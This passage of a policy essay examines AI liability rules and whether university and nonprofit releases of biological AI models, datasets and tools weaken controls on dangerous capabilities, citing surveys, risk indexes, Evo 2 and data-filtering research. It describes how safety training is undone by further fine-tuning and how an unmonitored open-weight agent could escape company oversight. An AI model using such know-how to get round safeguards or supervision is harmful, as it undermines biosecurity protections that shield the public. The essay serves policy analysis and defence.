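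The closest precedent is nuclear power. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, even if another company's component failed, and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. This is integrator-only liability with guaranteed funds for compensation. It works partly because there are few nuclear plants and governments know where they all are, whereas many people download models and governments don't know where they all are.

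The Product Liability Directive offers victims little protection when the liable party is insolvent. It allows member states to compensate them through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require it. By December 2030, the Commission must also report on the availability of product liability insurance.

### Proof, crime and deterred research

The calculation assumes that patients who sue always win, but their chance of winning matters as much as the university's share of liability. With equal several shares, the university gates only if it expects to lose more than half of the lawsuits, and with a 75% share that threshold falls to a third.

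The patients' chances against it could easily be lower than that, because faults in a fine-tuned model are hard to trace. Under the Product Liability Directive, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive's introduction gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, as long as other causes don't fully explain it. Rules like these may help an injured person more than changing who is liable.

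The case also assumes that the patients can find the startup. If the person who misused the model is anonymous, neither several liability nor joint and several liability is very satisfactory. Under several liability, the victim cannot recover that person's share, so a woman depicted in a deepfake would recover only part of her loss at best. Joint and several liability makes the publisher pay that share too, so a laboratory would have to cover harm caused by any stranger who downloads its work.

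She might not have a claim under the European Product Liability Directive, which covers medically recognised psychological harm but not a privacy violation or discrimination alone. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool can't use the directive either. Both she and the applicant would have a better chance under the American AI LEAD Act, a bill that counts financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as harm.

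A publisher will also argue that a criminal broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept that someone else's deliberate crime relieves an earlier, careless party of liability. American courts generally make an exception when the earlier conduct was careless because of the risk of that very crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. A developer who releases an image model today, knowing what people did with Stable Diffusion, looks a lot like the landlord. In Europe, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, for example when a hacker exploits a security flaw. It is less clear that a model is defective because it does what a criminal asks.

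The largest omission is the value of the research. Suppose the university's model is worth $2 million to society, but the university receives only $300,000 of that in grants and reputation. Under joint and several liability, a gated release costs the university $200,000 for the gating and $150,000 for its share of the remaining risk. It therefore publishes nothing, although a gated release would have left society $1.6 million better off. Under negligence, the university pays only for the gating, so it publishes.

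Gating also prevents some research, because some good researchers will not apply or will not get in. On the original figures, gating produces a net benefit of $600,000. If it prevents more than $600,000 worth of research, the university should release the model openly, and a sensible negligence rule would take the lost research into account.

These numbers are a reason to treat the university and the startup differently. The startup earns revenue from selling a product, so it is reasonable to hold it strictly liable and make insurance compulsory, which would pay the patients in full. The university gives most of the benefit away, so it should be liable only if it was careless. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares liability approaches for AI agents and calls for more work on combining them.

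Under negligence, the institute with $3 million would still forgo access checks, because they cost $200,000 and its expected liability is $150,000. Its funder could solve this more cheaply than a court by paying for the checks in the original grant and making them a condition of the grant.

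## Whether research releases weaken control of dangerous capabilities

Access checks matter more when the worst outcome is an epidemic than when it is a missing allergy, because no lawsuit could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Governments and AI companies therefore try to prevent such harm in advance by controlling dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological agents or cyberattacks. The worry about research releases is that they offer a way around these controls:

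1. Controls on dangerous capabilities apply mainly to large commercial developers.
2. Universities and nonprofits publish models, datasets and tools that those controls don't cover.
3. People can combine these components with one another or with a company's model.
4. Nobody can undo a publication.
5. Someone could therefore assemble a dangerous capability even though no publisher had broken a duty.

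The attacker would be committing a crime, but each publisher further up the chain could truthfully say that it had followed the rules.

Biology is the best test of this argument because universities build most biological AI models. These models learn from DNA, proteins and other molecules much as a language model learns from text, and researchers use them to design drugs and find the mutations that cause disease. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains why some of these models worry biosecurity experts. A tool that helps vaccine designers understand a new virus might also help someone design a more harmful one.

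### Who the controls cover

American AI laws apply mainly to large companies. California's and New York's laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest biology-specific models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, took around 10²⁴. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that computing power may be a poor guide to the risk of such tools, and Epoch AI thinks that progress in biology depends more on the supply and quality of data than on computing power. A small model trained on the right data could therefore be more hazardous than a large one and still fall far below the threshold.

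Voluntary precautions follow the same pattern. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading language models in its survey but only 1.4% of the other models. This is partly because a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, while a biological model cannot because it has no representation of the user's intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that controls outside the model, such as limits on who can get it, must provide most of the protection.

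Older rules on biological research have the opposite bias to the AI laws. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point out that the main American biosafety guidelines bind institutions that take government grants and leave much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. But those guidelines were written for laboratory experiments, so a university that trains a model on public data, without handling a pathogen, may fall outside both the AI laws and the laboratory rules.

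### What universities and nonprofits publish

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes Epoch AI's earlier survey of more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, though the most capable, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. The 2026 survey covered 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading language models, and had similar results.

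| What the developers published or documented | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Any safeguard against misuse | 3.2% |
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

Leading language models account for more than half of the models with safeguards, which leaves only about 17 biology-specific ones. Epoch AI's staff checked by hand every safeguard their software found, but the software may have missed some, and safeguards that papers don't mention weren't counted. Many of the models surveyed pose little risk and don't need a safeguard, so the 3.2% doesn't measure negligence.

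Most developers don't release their models' weights, which partly answers the bypass argument. But Carter and Butchello explain that withholding weights helps less than it seems to, because someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, and most biological models are small. Withholding weights works well only when training is too expensive for most people or the data are not public.

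A better guide to the dangerous part of the field is an index that RAND, a research institute, built in 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team found 1,131 tools and scored 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

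According to Zakaria, over 60% of the red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13. The method partly explains that figure, because the assessment considered a tool's maturity and availability as well as its capabilities, and an open tool is by definition more available. The index was meant to help choose tools for closer testing, so a red rating is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that anyone could cause an epidemic with the tool.

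The index and the survey both suggest that the problem is concentrated in a few dozen tools at most, which makes it far more manageable than the term "biological AI" implies. It is harder to manage politically because the 57 tools came from 24 countries, and a law in any one country would miss many of them.

Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 it considers notable. Meta developed ESM-2, a protein model that 58 later models build on, more than any other. For much of the field, it would therefore be wrong to blame universities for publishing what responsible companies withhold.

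### Combining the parts

Biological tools are hard to use without training because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the input and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which are language models that can plan and operate other software, may lower this barrier. Recent tests suggest that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating these tools. The Forum also warns that agents could help experts do things that are now impractical, and could use published papers and open software to approximate a restricted tool.

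The Forum represents large AI companies, which have an interest in drawing attention to other people's tools, yet its brief also gives its own members many responsibilities. They can't monitor every laboratory's software, but they can see which tools their agents are using, require extra authorisation for risky work and have a person review it. This limits the bypass argument considerably, because a company can still intervene if an attacker needs its agent to operate a university's tool. To escape supervision, the attacker would have to use an agent built on open weights or have enough expertise to work without one.

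Software alone can't make anyone ill. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the risk comes from combining advanced AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful by itself. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders, and the Forum counts this among the safeguards that don't depend on any AI developer. Screeners have to keep updating their methods as AI design tools improve, but a university can't remove this control by publishing a model.

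It is plausible that people can combine components into something dangerous, but the evidence is thin. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, said in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia, than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

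### Publication can't be undone

The claim that research releases weaken control of dangerous capabilities is the best-supported part of the argument. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that once weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". LAION's recall and the surviving copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 support this conclusion.

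The permanence of a release does more harm in some fields than in others. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as programmers fix those flaws, although the fixes may come too late for many people. Human biology can't be patched like software, so hazardous knowledge about it stays hazardous until somebody develops a vaccine or treatment.

The permanence of releases is also a reason to concentrate on what has not yet been published. Trying to restrict old datasets that thousands of laboratories already hold would annoy honest researchers and achieve little. A developer planning a new release can still choose whether and how to publish it.

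### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, faced this decision with Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. The institute developed it with the chipmaker Nvidia and scientists from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes training on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual rule of thumb gives

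6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one forty-fifth of California's threshold. The team published the weights, code and training data without a research-only restriction, though such a restriction would have done little to deter an attacker.

The team's main precaution was to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, from the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report from March 2026, says that tests confirmed the exclusion made the model worse at tasks involving human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". Later research summarised by Bloomfield and colleagues found that further training can restore some of the lost ability, so the exclusion offers less protection once the weights are public.

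The institute deserves credit for doing this when no law required it. It consulted a Stanford medical professor's group on responsible release and tested whether its safeguard worked, which very few developers of biological models do. Openness also brought benefits. Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which variants of a breast cancer gene were harmful, and other scientists have since used it to study Alzheimer's disease and livestock. But people have downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub alone, so the institute could not withdraw it if someone discovered a serious danger.

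Evo 2, a nonprofit release, also depended heavily on companies. Training took several months on more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked on the project during a sabbatical. There is no sign that anyone used the institute to avoid responsibility, since Nvidia is publicly a co-developer and offers the model on its own platform. But a company that supplies this much computing can require an independent safety review before release, much as a grant-maker can pay for access checks. Such reviews would help with the few very large biological models, though most models in Epoch AI's survey are small enough to train without such a sponsor.

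### A safeguard from a nonprofit

EleutherAI, which put pirated books into The Pile, has since helped produce one of the more promising safeguards for open language models. Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests after it has already learned hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and Oxford note that others can consistently undo such safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of further training. They tested whether a model never trained on the material would be harder to misuse.

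The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered the text. They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents, which the makers of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, give only to people who register. Software then searched the training text for these terms and kept the more than 90% of documents that contained too few of them to need further review. The strictest filter discarded all the others. A gentler version sent some of them to a small classifier, a model trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. In the final stage of training, this reduced the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5%.

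The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did badly on WMDP's biology questions, as the team intended, and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else the team measured. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

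These results are impressive for a method that takes so little compute, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, so they don't show that the filter would hold against an attacker with far greater resources. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge from the data that remained. A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further.

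The team released its models with and without the safeguards so that others could study the difference. Any company can now copy the method. If a precaution costs about 1% of the training budget, a developer who publishes a powerful model without it may find it harder to argue in court that reasonable care was too expensive. The developer's best reply would be that the filter also removes biology that honest users need.

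### Tiered access to biological data

Each developer who filters data has to guess what is dangerous. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University complains that developers have no expert guidance on this, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Pannu and colleagues want governments to decide which data need protection before developers get them. More than 100 researchers called for controls like these after a conference at Asilomar in California. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, and a companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out five levels.

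| Level | What a researcher would need | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Logs of who uses the data |
| 2 | An accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
| 3 | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Screening in advance | The same, with stricter identity checks |

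The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. The rules would apply only to new data, because old data cannot be recalled. At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that somebody had checked. This resembles the sandbox that American senators suggested for LLaMA. Health researchers already use such systems for patients' records, though not for training very large AI models.

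Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write the rules and apply them to companies as well as universities. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The deadline and appeals matter because American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and applicants have found some of their decisions arbitrary. On these points the proposal is better developed than Atkinson's safe harbour.

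Carter and Butchello propose similar tiers of access for the tools themselves. Only tools with very little potential for misuse would be fully open. For riskier tools, a developer could keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests, which would require less vetting than giving them the weights. Google DeepMind already does this with AlphaFold 3. Carter and Butchello also insist on fair access for legitimate users in unusual circumstances, and ask funders to provide cheap hosting so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

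The most serious objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals, asks how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But nobody knows at the start of an outbreak whether it will be significant, and a board that waits for certainty would delay the people trying to find out. It would be safer to lift the restrictions automatically as soon as a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases, and to reimpose them on later data if the alarm is false.

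Light access controls don't have to be slow. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, and Epoch AI counted 38 models trained on its data. But these controls are closer to level 1 than to level 4, and nobody has tested the stricter levels in an emergency.

Nobody knows how much data the rules would have to cover. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are hypotheses and that some models do well without the specialised data they most want to protect. If models can learn dangerous skills from ordinary data, the system would need revision, and its narrow restrictions might have to cover much more data.

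Supporters of open research still stand to gain from the proposal. If an attacker can't get the data needed to retrain a model for harmful uses, a university has less reason to keep the model closed.

### Companies that publish their weights

Companies, many of them Chinese, release the strongest open-weight general-purpose models, with no research exemption or careless laboratory involved. For these models, company releases are a simpler explanation of weakened control than the bypass argument.

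In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to the report, an American AI developer tested the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

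The chairmen want Americans to stop depending on Chinese models, and the developer behind the comparison presumably competes with Zhipu, so both have reasons to stress the danger. But NIST, the government's standards agency, also identified the model as the most capable open one for cyberattacks. The report also describes actual break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly carried out with an open-source security-testing tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

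The South Korean case supports part of the bypass argument, since the attacker apparently combined components from different publishers. It doesn't support blaming research releases, because the model came from a company. Demand for these models doesn't depend on research either. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used the models for customer assistance, programming and inventory.

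A university that publishes a language model today therefore adds very little to what criminals can already get. *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, stopped training its unfiltered model once the model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Anyone looking for a capable assistant would download a free Chinese model instead.

However, strong open models make academic biology releases more important. To operate a university's tool without a company noticing, an attacker would need an agent that nobody monitors, and an open model could be that agent. The two kinds of release may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and no publisher is responsible for the combination.

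### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of open release often ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of the information and tools people already have. This is the right place to start, because if a search engine or an older model gives the same help, withholding a new model hinders research without protecting anyone.

The evidence for a large marginal risk in biology has been weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of language models and biological tools and found them immature and often speculative. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now badly out of date because those models are, but better evidence has been slow to arrive. Epoch AI reviewed developers' own tests and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mostly because the tests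 couldn't show whether they can. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking extra precautions. Studies of what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help would be more informative.

The test works badly when a harm needs several components, as in the bypass argument. Suppose a dangerous task requires three tools and three laboratories publish one each. The first two releases add nothing, because nobody can do the task until the third. Under the test, only the third laboratory is to blame, although the attacker needed all three tools. If two laboratories publish near-identical versions of the last tool, each can say that its own release made no difference.

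Small increases also add up. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 3% of its previous level, every publisher can call its own increase trivial, yet together they raise the chance by about a third. Judging a whole class of releases at once, as under the data levels, would be fairer than asking each laboratory whether its own contribution was decisive.

Any such judgement has to count how public research helps defence. Scientists who track new pathogens, design vaccines or improve DNA screening need many of the tools that worry biosecurity experts, and they work at far more institutions than a few large companies. WMDP and the filtering experiments also came from researchers who published their methods. Some defensive work is too sensitive to publish openly. Microsoft and a biosecurity nonprofit used tiered access for data and tools from a study of weaknesses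 in DNA screening, so that screening companies could fix the problems without everyone else learning how to exploit them.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for specialised biological tools and new data about dangerous pathogens, which American AI laws do not cover and nobody can withdraw once released. It probably applies to only a small part of the field, such as the 13 tools that RAND and its partner rated red. It is a good reason to check who gets those tools, but not to restrict the hundreds of models that design ordinary drugs.

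For cyberattacks and general-purpose language models, research-only releases are now a minor part of the problem, because companies publish much stronger models that tighter rules for universities would not affect. Filtering training data is a better use of effort, since companies can do it too, but it suits knowledge that a model can do without. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model that writes good software has to understand much of what makes software insecure.

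The largest unknown is whether an open language model and an open biological tool would together give an amateur or a moderately skilled biologist real help in developing a weapon. The Forum, RAND and Epoch AI have studied parts of this question, but surveying safeguards and rating tools can't settle it. Outsiders also know little about the biological models that drug companies keep for their own use.

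Some of the evidence is restricted. Epoch AI removed details of safeguards from its public database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate interest, and RAND will reserve its most detailed assessments for trusted governments. These restrictions are sensible, but they leave an ordinary laboratory with little evidence to use when it decides whether to publish. RAND is also developing a calculator that would let the makers of a tool estimate its risk, which should help laboratories that have no biosecurity expert.
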